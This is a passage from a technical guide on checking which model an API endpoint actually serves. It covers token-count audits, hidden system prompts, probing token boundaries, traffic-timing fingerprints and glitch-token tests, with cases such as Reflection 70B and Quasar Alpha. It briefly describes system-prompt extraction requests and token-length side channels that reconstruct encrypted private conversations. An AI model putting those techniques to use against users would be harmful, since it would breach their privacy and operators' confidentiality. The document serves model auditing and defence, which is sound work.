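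Parikh used gaps of this kind to check the bills in the October 2026 audit of 96 endpoints. For 95 of them, Parikh could compare the input-token count with the most common count among other providers of the same model. Nineteen endpoints charged for more input tokens than their peers, including all four whose one-word answers had failed to match the claimed model. The other 15 gave answers that did match. Three of those were Llama 3.3 70B endpoints with 25 extra tokens, and two were DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints with 79.

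A surplus by itself was poor evidence of substitution, since only about one in five endpoints with a surplus also failed the answer test. It was more useful as a screen, because none of the 76 endpoints without a surplus failed that test.

Four days later Parikh sent each of the four suspects three messages: a one-word question from the audit, the same question preceded by a one-line system prompt (an instruction the caller can place ahead of the conversation), and a longer message. The table gives the number of input tokens charged above the peers' count.

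| Endpoint sold as | One-word question | With a system prompt | Longer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +19 | +1 | +19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +79 | +79 | +79 |

The surpluses on Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed the same on all three messages. Parikh attributes them to fixed prefixes, though a longer chat template would give the same result.

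The Kimi K2.5 surplus stayed at 19 tokens when the message grew longer but fell to one when Parikh supplied a system prompt. The operator had probably set a default system prompt, which Parikh's prompt replaced. This test is easy to add to any audit. Here it also ruled out the default prompt as the cause of the odd answers, because the endpoint still answered like the older Kimi K2 after the prompt was replaced. The most likely remaining cause is that reasoning was switched off.

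A matching tokenizer does not prove a matching model, as the DeepSeek V4 Flash case suggests. The suspect provider's token counts matched DeepSeek's tokenizer plus 79 tokens, but its answers suggested that it was not running DeepSeek's weights. Two other providers had the same surplus and answered normally. If all three used the same hidden text, that text did not cause the suspect's behaviour, but hidden texts with the same token count can have different wording.

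### The Maverick endpoint

Based on the table, the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick might have had a three-token prefix, with one stray token in the system prompt test. Parikh then sent three more messages without a system prompt and compared the billed token counts with those from providers of the real Maverick and of Gemma 4 31B.

| Message | Suspect | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick | Suspect minus Maverick |
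|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is today's date?" | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| A request to quote any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| A question about its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 | 3 |

Across the six different messages, the gap between the billed token count and Maverick's was three tokens on four messages, four on one and five on one. This variation is evidence against the real Maverick with a fixed prefix, but it would have been weak evidence on its own. If Parikh had sent only the four messages with a gap of three, the billed counts would have been exactly what a fixed prefix would produce. All the messages were also in ordinary English, which is a poor test for telling tokenizers apart.

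The exact match with Gemma 4 is stronger evidence because the token counts agreed without an offset. The endpoint's behaviour was also consistent with Gemma 4. When Parikh ranked 94 models by how well they explained the endpoint's one-word answers, Gemma 4 31B came first and Maverick 91st. When asked about its instructions, the model said in all three samples that Google had trained it, whereas two other Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time.

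Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The next day OpenRouter traced Parikh's requests to the provider's endpoint in its own records and reproduced the counts. This makes a logging mistake by Parikh very unlikely, although OpenRouter did not report an independent test of which model was running. The provider claimed to be serving the official release, which is in FP8, a format that stores a model's weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory. FP8 does not affect how the tokenizer splits text, so it would not explain the token counts.

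### How much hidden text a bill reveals

Billed input tokens can also reveal text that a developer adds to prompts for its own model. For example, Parikh's date question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o, but as 181 on MiniMax M3, 211 on both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, 243 on Writer's Palmyra X5, and 1,247 on Grok 4.7.

Parikh made these calls through OpenRouter, so he could not tell whether OpenRouter or the developer had added the text. xAI, which develops Grok, says its endpoints add predefined tokens to each request and count them as part of the caller's input. This is consistent with xAI having added the prefix in Grok's case, though the statement does not include the length or contents of the added text.

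Grok 4.7 also shows how a constant gap can mislead. Its token count exceeded GPT-4o's by the same amount on every message Parikh sent, which by the reasoning above would suggest a shared tokenizer. But Parikh used GPT-4o only as a rough baseline, because tokenizers differ, and the few messages were probably too similar to expose a difference, as Xi's three short questions were for Ox Alpha and Step 3.7 Flash.

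Some hidden prefixes may vary in length. Kimi K3's billed token count for the date question ranged from 90 to 93. The prefix might include text that changes between calls, or the gateway might have used more than one provider.

Other hidden text is never included in the billed token count, such as the text that gave the date to GPT-5 and four other models. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models had not received this text and could not give the date, but the API billed the same 11 tokens for them as for GPT-5.

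*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave the correct date on OpenAI's own API more than a year earlier, so the gateway can't be the only source of the date. When Willison supplied his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. Supplying a system prompt therefore doesn't always remove the hidden one, although it did on the Kimi K2.5 endpoint.

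Anthropic says its token-counting service may include tokens that it adds automatically and does not charge for. This could mislead an auditor who takes the reference counts from that service and the suspect's counts from a reseller's bill. The two might differ by a constant amount even if the reseller was passing on the genuine model unchanged. Taking both counts from bills avoids the problem.

### Departures from the official template

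Parikh's method needs several providers of the same model. For open-weight models, the developer's published template can serve as the reference instead. Wang and colleagues used these templates in their scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the official token count.

They sent four messages: an empty message, a single character, a single character with an empty system prompt, and a passage of about 20 tokens for the model to continue. Blank fields can bring out quirks unrelated to ordinary use, so the 44% figure uses only the plain single character and the passage. They then sorted the endpoints by pattern. Some had a constant surplus, some had a constant deficit, some gave different counts for identical requests, and some differed in another repeatable way.

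Wang and colleagues treat a constant surplus as a sign of hidden text, and only the nine endpoints described in the previous section had one. The 44% figure is therefore not the share of providers that insert their own instructions. A constant deficit, for instance, means the provider uses a shorter template than the official one.

Five of the nine had a surplus of only one token, which is too short for a useful instruction and could easily be an extra line break or control token in the template. The largest surplus, 25 tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, may also have an innocent explanation. Meta's official template for recent Llama models inserts two lines giving the model's knowledge cut-off and the current date. Wang and colleagues removed those lines from their reference count because providers may legitimately leave them out, so a provider that kept Meta's template intact would appear to have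 added text. This could account for the 25 tokens, and also for the 25 extra tokens that Parikh found on three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints. Counting the two lines and the markers around them with Llama's tokenizer would test this.

Wang and colleagues say that the scan does not catch substituted models and was not designed to. Its messages were so short that another tokenizer could easily have produced the same small gap on all of them. An endpoint like Parikh's false Maverick could therefore have shown a constant surplus and looked like the right model with a hidden prompt.

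### Missing and restated counts

All these comparisons are valid only if the endpoint returns a token count and that count comes from the model's own tokenizer, and either condition may not hold.

A missing count may result from how the auditor made the request. Many APIs can stream a reply, sending it in small pieces as the model generates it. OpenAI says its Chat Completions API includes usage figures in a stream only if the caller asks for them. They then arrive in an extra piece at the end, which the caller may never receive if the connection breaks. Turning streaming off is the simplest remedy, but it won't help if the provider doesn't report the figures. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* says every response includes full usage details, yet Chen received 157 successful replies without an input count.

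A gateway may also restate the count in a different unit. OpenRouter's ordinary replies once carried a standardised count that did not depend on the model, so it would have been useless for identifying a tokenizer. Its current documentation says that the counts in these replies now come from the model's native tokenizer. OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation* lists two input-token fields in the record of a past call, "tokens_prompt" and "native_tokens_prompt". An auditor should use "native_tokens_prompt", which is the count reported by the provider. Anyone reusing old OpenRouter data needs to check which kind of count it contains.

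Parikh's results support OpenRouter's description. The false Maverick endpoint had the same model name as the genuine ones but different token counts. If OpenRouter had counted every message with one standard tokenizer, or had chosen the tokenizer by the name on the listing, the counts would have differed by at most a fixed amount.

Other gateway software still falls back on a substitute tokenizer in some cases. LiteLLM gives developers a common interface to many providers, and its counting function normally gets token counts from the provider. LiteLLM's *Token Counting* says that if the provider has no counting service, the function runs OpenAI's tiktoken library locally unless the user has set the model's own tokenizer. The documentation lists Groq, Together AI, Fireworks AI and OpenRouter among these providers. A product that showed its customers these counts could make a Llama or Qwen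 model look as if it used an OpenAI tokenizer. The usage figures in the provider's reply are a safer source.

A dishonest gateway can also rewrite the figures to match whichever model it claims to sell.

### Models that share a tokenizer

Accurate counts can't separate models that use the same tokenizer. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured two Claude models with Anthropic's counting service on three days in September 2026. It started from the words "I ate" and recorded how much various additions raised the token count. The increases were the same for both models except when the addition was a trailing space. That difference might distinguish the two models, but it could reflect how the service handles spaces at the end of a message and might disappear after an update.

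The same problem can arise between developers. According to Parikh, Writer's technical report on Palmyra x6 names GLM-5.2 as the base model. If Writer kept GLM's tokenizer, the token counts from an endpoint serving Palmyra x6 would match GLM-5.2's on every probe string once the auditor had removed the hidden text. The counts could then support the claim that the endpoint uses a GLM tokenizer, but not that it serves a model released by Zhipu.

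Two tokenizers can produce equal counts while splitting a text in different places. For example, 1234 is two tokens whether it is split into 123 and 4 or into 1 and 234. In the Claude measurements, as a number grew to 40 digits, the token count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after it. This fits a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left, but the researchers could not exclude one that regroups the earlier digits as the number grows.

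## Finding token boundaries in the output

Many services return no usage figures, and two tokenizers can give equal counts for a text even if they split it in different places. An auditor can avoid both problems by finding where the tokens in a reply begin and end, which requires either a limit on the reply's length or a stream that delivers it in pieces. The auditor asks the model to repeat a string, then compares the breaks in its output with the places where each candidate tokenizer splits that string.

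### Capping the reply

Most APIs let the caller set a maximum number of output tokens. The server stops the model at that number, even in the middle of a word.

1. Choose a string that the candidate tokenizers cut differently.
2. Ask the model to repeat the string and write nothing else, at temperature zero.
3. Set the output limit to one token and record the reply.
4. Raise the limit by one and ask again, until the whole string appears. The text added at each step is one token.
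5. Run the candidate tokenizers on the string and compare their cuts with the model's.

Two of OpenAI's public tokenizers provide an example. GPT-4 uses cl100k_base, which has 100,277 tokens, and GPT-5 uses o200k_base, which has 200,019, according to a guide from the University of New Mexico. Both use three tokens for "strawberry", so a count can't tell them apart. The first cuts the word into *str*, *aw* and *berry*, and the second into *st*, *raw* and *berry*. A model that repeats the word with these cuts gives the following replies:

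| Output limit | cl100k_base | o200k_base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | str | st |
| 2 | straw | straw |
| 3 | strawberry | strawberry |

Only the one-token limit separates the two, because both have a boundary after "straw". Anyone can check the cuts by running both tokenizers in tiktoken:

```python
import tiktoken
for name in ("cl100k_base", "o200k_base"):
    enc = tiktoken.get_encoding(name)
    print(name, [enc.decode([t]) for t in enc.encode("strawberry")])
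```

With a space in front, "strawberry" is a single token in both vocabularies, so the word would show no difference in the middle of a sentence. An opening quotation mark or a "Sure" also uses up part of the token limit. The auditor should therefore get one full reply first and check that it contains only the string.

A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same string into tokens, and a model can in principle produce any of them. It will usually produce its tokenizer's normal split, because its training text was split that way. One unusual split is still not enough to reject a candidate. Testing more strings is a better check than repeating the request at temperature zero, which will probably reproduce the same split.

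If a server rejects very low limits, the auditor can have the model repeat a longer text with the probe string near the end, and start from the lowest limit the server allows.

If the service does report input token counts, they provide another way to look for boundaries. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* describes splitting a string at some point, counting the two parts separately and adding the counts. If the sum differs from the count for the whole string, the point is not a boundary. An equal sum does not prove that the point is a boundary, although the report treats it as proof. For example, a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left cuts 1234 into 123 and 4. The parts 1 and 234 are also one token each, so the sum matches even though there is no boundary after the 1. A model with that tokenizer, asked to repeat the number with a limit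 of one output token, would return 123.

### Reading boundaries from a stream

Capping the output length takes a separate request for every token. A streamed reply can reveal all the token boundaries in one request, if the server sends each token in its own chunk. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reported that most services sent each token as soon as the model had generated it.

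The best-known use of streaming to find token boundaries is *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (2024), which reconstructed a tokenizer that Anthropic had not published. Rando and Tramèr asked Claude to repeat "asdfasdfasdf" and watched the network traffic in Anthropic's developer console. The string arrived in fragments, so the server was not sending whole words. To check whether the fragments were tokens, they capped the reply at one token and then at two. Claude returned "as" and then "asdf", which matched the fragments, and several other strings gave the same result.

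They also compared the number of chunks with the number of output tokens the API reported. The API's figure was always three higher, perhaps because it included markers for the start and end of the reply. For "Security by obscurity is not a good idea.", their program found 10 tokens and the API reported 13. Most words in that sentence were single tokens, but "obscurity" was two, *obsc* and *urity*. The constant surplus is a useful check because a chunk containing two tokens should raise it to four.

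The reconstruction covers only the tokens in texts that someone has asked Claude to repeat. The program saves each new token to a file and flags any text that Claude failed to copy exactly. Rando and Tramèr invited users to pool their files. They did not estimate how much of the vocabulary they had recovered or report an error rate. They thought the result was probably a close approximation but said its accuracy was unclear.

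Line breaks caused the main known errors. The stream put a line break and the token after it into one chunk, although tests with output limits suggested that they were two tokens. Rando and Tramèr recommended removing line breaks from the text and counting each one as a token. But the token-counter report found that Claude encodes two consecutive line breaks as a single token. If that is right, their method overcounts tokens at blank lines.

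The 2024 vocabulary probably still applies to older Claude models but not to recent ones. *ctok*, an unofficial program for estimating Claude's token counts, uses one vocabulary for every model from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 and another for Opus 4.7 and later models such as Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. This agrees with Willison's observation about Opus 4.7. In *ctok*, "hello" is one token for the older models and two (*h*, *ello*) for Opus 4.8. These splits are guesses, because *ctok*'s developers inferred the vocabulary from token counts, and where several splits fit a count, the program prints one of them.

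It is less clear whether the streaming method itself still works on Claude. According to the November 2026 documentation for *ctok*, Claude does not expose token boundaries, but the documentation doesn't describe any test of the stream. An auditor can find out by repeating Rando and Tramèr's comparison of the chunks with the capped replies. If the chunks are larger than tokens, the capped replies can still show the boundaries.

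### What spoils the reading

A server may collect several tokens before it sends a chunk. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) recorded whether each of 15 AI services sent tokens singly, in pairs or in larger buffers. If the server groups whole tokens, the end of each chunk is still a token boundary. The auditor can reject any candidate tokenizer that would put a token across that boundary, but can't see the boundaries inside the chunk. A gateway that regroups the text by words or characters removes even this evidence.

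Speculative decoding has a similar effect. To save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, keeping those it accepts. The server may then send all the accepted tokens at once. The number accepted varies from step to step, so chunk sizes vary even when the tokenizer doesn't change. Providers may also alter chunk sizes deliberately to conceal information. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study that recommends padding packets and combining tokens to stop eavesdroppers from exploiting these patterns.

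Some characters, including many emoji, take more than one token, and the first of these tokens has no readable text. With a limit of one token, the server may return nothing or a replacement symbol, and in a stream it may hold the fragments back until the character is complete. Plain letters and digits avoid this problem, but capital letters might cause a similar one on Claude, because *ctok* models them as lower-case text with added markers. If Claude generates such a marker as a separate token, raising the limit by one to include it would add no visible text.

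Hidden reasoning is harder to work around because, on many services, reasoning tokens count towards the output limit even when the caller can't see them. With a limit of three tokens, a model may use all three on reasoning and return no text. Raising the limit eventually produces some text, but the amount of reasoning can change from call to call, so the auditor can't tell how many tokens the visible reply contains. Turning reasoning off solves this where the service allows it.

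Finally, a wrapper may edit the reply. A filter that deletes a competitor's name, for example, would make the repeated string look shorter than it was. Users accused the makers of Reflection 70B of running a filter like this.

### The Reflection 70B dispute

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. He described it as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on data from the startup Glaive (VentureBeat, 2024). Outside testers could not reproduce his benchmark results with the published weights. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private API, where scores were higher. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, repeated its tests on the API but could not confirm which model it had reached, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised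 performance* (2024).

Other users then tried to identify the model behind the API by comparing where its replies broke off at a token limit with where those of known models did. A version of Llama 3.1 with further training should still split text into tokens as Llama does. The testers concluded that the API was using Claude's tokenizer and forwarding requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Contributors to gileneo's *Report*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, also noted that users had got the API to reveal its system message and to answer questions in ways that pointed to Claude. The API seemed to remove the word "Claude" from its replies, which an accidental connection to the wrong model would not easily explain. One contributor thought the API had later switched to GPT-4o, but called this an assumption.

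Some of the argument arose because people were testing two different things, the published weights and the hosted API. A user called nisten ran the published weights on a local computer, got results that didn't fit the accusation and blamed OpenRouter for the confusion. Someone replied in Gileneo's thread that OpenRouter had only forwarded requests to Shumer's private API. The local test could only show which tokenizer the published files used, and Enigrand (2024), in *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B was sonnet 3.5*, argued that it did not rule out the accusation against the API. Enigrand suggested instead that the published and hosted models were different.

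Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, published a post-mortem about a month after the launch. VentureBeat reports that he accepted that users could reproduce some of the strange behaviour, but denied using Claude's API or filtering any words. He said the API ran on Glaive's own computers and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers. He also released the model's weights, training data and training scripts, and blamed a bug in the evaluation code for some of the inflated scores.

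Training data could explain why a Llama model would call itself Claude, but not why its replies would have Claude's token boundaries. If the testers correctly recorded where the replies were cut, the boundaries were the strongest evidence that the API was not serving a version of Llama. They were weaker evidence that it was serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet in particular, because the Claude 3 models appear to have used the same tokenizer.

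The released files couldn't settle the matter, because they don't show what the server was running in early September. One Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model to call itself Claude. The testers' evidence was also limited, because it was largely screenshots from a service that its operators could change at any time. Server logs from Glaive, or Anthropic's records of requests from Glaive's account, could have resolved the dispute, but no independent investigator published an examination of either.

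### Timing and packet length

Even when encryption hides the text of a stream, the size of each packet can reveal the length of the token inside it. Weiss and colleagues found that some services sent the whole reply so far in each message, so each message grew by the length of the new token. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." gives token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word. The two OpenAI tokenizers would split "strawberry" into tokens of lengths 3, 2, 5 and 2, 3, 5 respectively, so packet lengths could in principle identify a tokenizer from a known text.

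Weiss and colleagues used the token lengths to reconstruct private conversations rather than to identify the model. Across 10,000 GPT-4 replies, they recovered the opening segment with high accuracy in 27% of cases and its topic in about 53%. Services have since begun to close this leak. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* reports that the company, which hosts models and runs a gateway, worked with the researchers and patched its own services. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or later combined packet sizes with timing on 28 models, but they too tried to infer a prompt's topic rather than which model had answered it.

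The time between tokens can help identify the model. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had several small models repeat identical text on the same GPU and found a distinct pattern of delays for each one. They then trained a classifier on 36 features of packet timing and size, and tested it on 16 small open models and ten closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. For the closed models, they report that accuracy remained high when they collected the test data on a different day from the training data, and when they used a different network or a VPN.

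Alhazbi and colleagues wanted to identify the model behind a reseller that passes requests to another company's model and blocks questions about its identity. They assumed that such a reseller would not disguise the timing, because delays would make the service worse. However, they tested closed models on the developers' own websites, not through a reseller. They also say that the timing pattern depends partly on the hardware, so the same open weights could look different at two hosts.

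A larger experiment raises further doubts about how much of the pattern comes from the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on one server and sent each of 60 prompts to every model 100 times. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time on average across the ten models. With 20 models, accuracy in a matched test was 92.2%. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%.

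Timing alone gave only 66.5%, while features of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction) gave 94.2%. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied within a model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the server may have sent different metadata for each model. If each chunk included the model's name, for example, the length of the name could have identified the model, and a reseller could remove that clue by changing the name.

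The classifier could distinguish two models built on the same Qwen3-14B base, so it was detecting more than the architecture. Pouryousef and colleagues interpret the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. The classifier always chose from a fixed list of models, so it would have misidentified any model outside the list. The training and test data came from the same server, a condition that an auditor can't normally reproduce with someone else's service.

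## Rare strings, under-trained tokens and control tokens

Some strings cause one model to make mistakes that other models don't. Most vocabularies contain under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data. A model asked to repeat one often writes something else. An auditor can see this mistake in the reply, so the test works even when the service returns no usage figures and does not stream.

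### Why some tokens go untrained

Developers build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A string that is frequent in the first gets its own token, but that token may almost never appear in training if the string is rare in the second. Because the developers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published their tokenizer's data, *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) could trace several odd tokens to single documents. One document, a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect, produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch".

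Byte-pair encoding also creates rare tokens, because it keeps every intermediate piece. The first toy tokenizer still has the token *lo* after it has learned *low*. If *w* followed nearly every *lo* in the model's training text, the model would hardly ever see *lo* by itself. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such leftovers make up about 10% of some widely used vocabularies. Qwen's " includ" is an example. Misspellings and unusual punctuation still produce many of these leftovers now and then.

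A model has an input vector for each token, which it reads when the token appears in the text, and an output vector, which it uses to compute the token's logit. Some models use the same vector for both. If the two are separate, training changes an input vector only when its token appears, apart from weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights towards zero. The input vector of a token that never appeared in training therefore contains almost no information about the token's string.

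Output vectors change at every training step. Let $h$ be the network's internal vector, $w_i$ the output vector of token $i$ and $p_i$ the token's probability. The logit is $w_i \cdot h$, and a basic training step with learning rate $\eta$ makes the change

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. If the token is never correct, every step moves $w_i$ away from $h$ and lowers the logit. The trained model then has two problems with the string: it can't recognise the token in the prompt, and it gives the token almost no chance of appearing in the reply.

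### From SolidGoldMagikarp to automatic detection

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described the effect in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. When they grouped tokens by the similarity of their vectors, a few strange strings kept appearing near the centres of the groups. Their *SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that these tokens were the closest to the average of all 50,257 token vectors. Many of them made GPT-3 give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero. A commenter on the original post found several of the strings, including SolidGoldMagikarp, in a list of usernames.

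GPT-4 had similar tokens. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string may come from the Reddit user davidjl123, who posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.

People soon used these mistakes to identify models. A contributor to the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) asked several versions of GPT-3.5 to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably said "distribute", text-davinci-002 said "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often said one or the other. The contributor did not say how many trials they ran, but the results suggest that which wrong answer a model gives can help distinguish its version.

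Land and Bartolo replaced chance discoveries with a search of the whole vocabulary:

1. Convert each token to text and back. Set aside any token that doesn't survive, because no typed text can produce it, and any token that contains only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors look.
3. Prompt the model with the top 2%, using three repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely. Confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%.

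For models with separate input vectors, the ranking in step 2 uses the length of the input vector, with the shortest first. For the others, Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens that they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their output vectors. They then measure the cosine distance $d_i$ between each token's vector and that average $u$:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} w_j, \qquad d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}.$$

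A distance near zero means the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the unused tokens. In two dimensions, with $u = (1, 0)$, a token at $(2, 0.2)$ has a distance of 0.005 and one at $(0.3, 1.5)$ has a distance of 0.80.

On OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, the ranking closely followed how often each token occurred in that data. Prompting OLMo with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Prompting it with only the top-ranked 2% confirmed 175, so the smaller test found most of them.

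Across all the models, confirmed tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The table groups some of the models by tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 70B | 2,540 | 462 |
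| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 |

Models with the same tokenizer can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX has few, probably in part because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, while OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The pattern of failures on such tokens depends on the training as well as the vocabulary, so it can distinguish models that share a tokenizer, which token counting can't.

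Other failures are shared by model families whose tokenizers have a common origin. Alibaba and Meta built the Qwen and Llama 3 tokenizers by extending OpenAI's cl100k_base, and " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in Qwen1.5, Llama 3 and the older GPT-4 models. A model that can't repeat this string probably has a vocabulary derived from cl100k_base, but it could come from any of the three developers. Strings that a developer added to the vocabulary, such as "krvldkf" in Llama 3 or the Korean syllable 읤 in Qwen, are more specific to one family.

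### Closed and newer models

Only the developer can inspect a closed model's vectors, but an open model with the same tokenizer can supply candidate strings. Without one, the auditor has to use the API to search for candidates. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) searched GPT-4's vocabulary for tokens that led to low-confidence predictions, and found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies for $24.39.

A blogger called henry also searched through an API for *Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*. He removed entries with non-standard characters from DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary of 128,000, which left 70,698, and asked the model to repeat each one under two slightly different prompts. He then discarded trivial errors, such as added backslashes and changed spaces, along with refusals to repeat slurs. These are some of the failures that remained:

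| String | What DeepSeek wrote instead |
|---|---|
| " Nameeee" | ↑, 🗣️, "MR" and other symbols |
| "FullEDMFunc" | "FullMesh", "FullMoon", "FullDisclosure" |
| " everydaycalculation" | "percentcalc", "FractionCal", "youtube" |
| "tterligare" | "yttre", "Tillägg" |
| "etheless" | "theless", "nonetheless" |

He estimated that about a hundred more were words from Cebuano and other Philippine languages.

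GPT-5 also has such tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) reports that when asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two words are close in meaning, so the model had probably learned something about the token but not its spelling. The post found candidate tokens using the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. That model's tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*.

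The published weights also contained about 936 tokens with very short vectors, but these were mainly reserved control tokens and single bytes, which make poor probe strings. A short vector alone is not enough reason to choose a string. There is little evidence for the newest models. Sun and colleagues covered the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3, but a tokenizer shows only which tokens are likely to be rare. Anyone who wants to test for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 would first have to find strings that those models currently mishandle.

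### The repeat-back test

Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether an endpoint runs candidate A or candidate B.

1. Find under-trained tokens in A, from its weights or by searching its API.
2. Run both tokenizers on each string. Keep the strings that are one token in A and several ordinary tokens in B.
3. Ask reference copies of A and B to repeat each string. Keep those that A usually gets wrong and B usually copies.
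4. Mix in comparison strings that both models should copy, such as rare words, random letters and text in the same script.
5. Send everything to the unknown endpoint in a random order, with a new conversation for each request.
6. Repeat the test several times, and record the exact wrong answers as well as the number of failures.

Looking up a string in the vocabulary is not enough for step 2, because the tokenizer may never produce that token. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 emoji in the vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models that the tokenizer never produced. Spaces at the start or end of a string also matter. DeepSeek's own chat page removed them from messages, so henry had to use the API to send " Nameeee" by itself.

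The wording of the request can cause false failures. Models often drop a space after an opening quotation mark, even when repeating normal text. Land and Bartolo therefore disguised the test as a programming task. They presented the strings as passwords in a Python list, asked the model to put each on its own line, and warned that any change would break the application. They put a label in front of some strings so that none began with a space. An auditor who does this should tokenize the whole labelled string.

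Word fragments are weak probes because almost any model might "correct" *etheless* to *nonetheless*, whatever its tokenizer. It is much harder to explain as a correction when a model turns " Nameeee" into an arrow, especially if it copies comparison strings such as "Nameeeo" and "Bameeee" correctly.

To score the result, the auditor can compare how often each candidate would produce it. Suppose that the reference copy of A fails on 90% of the strings and B on 5%. Each failure by the endpoint multiplies the odds of A over B by $0.90/0.05 = 18$, and each correct copy multiplies them by $0.10/0.95 \approx 0.105$. Three failures and one correct copy give

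$$18^3 \times 0.105 \approx 610,$$

so the result favours A by about 610 to 1. This assumes that the strings fail independently. If a filter on the server damages unusual text, all of them may fail for the same reason, which the comparison strings should reveal. Ten repeats of one string shouldn't count as ten independent results either. The ratio also says nothing about a third candidate, C, that fails on the same strings.

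Two models giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of a match than both failing on the same string. Two models might both fail on " everydaycalculation", but it would be a more surprising coincidence if both wrote "percentcalc". Correct copies are good evidence against A only if A is a fixed set of weights, because the developer of a closed model can change how it treats a string without changing the model's name.

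Land and Bartolo used the test on several closed models. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with an earlier leak suggesting that Mistral derived the model from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed instead on strings that are typically under-trained in Mistral's own smaller models. The test therefore found a likely family for each model, but it could not show that either used the exact weights of a published model.

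### Quasar Alpha

The best-known use of an under-trained token on an anonymous model involved a single Chinese phrase. OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025) announced Quasar Alpha on 3 April 2025 as a free, early version of a model from an unnamed developer.

Reddit user nekofneko then noticed that the model mistranslated 给主人留下些什么吧 (roughly "leave something for the owner"). According to 16x Prompt, OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer encodes all nine characters as one token, number 177431, and users had already reported the same bug in GPT-4o. A tokenizer without this entry would have split the phrase into several common Chinese tokens, which a capable model should translate easily.

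Other clues in the API's replies pointed to OpenAI. On 14 April, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that Quasar Alpha and a second anonymous model, Optimus Alpha, had been tests of GPT-4.1.

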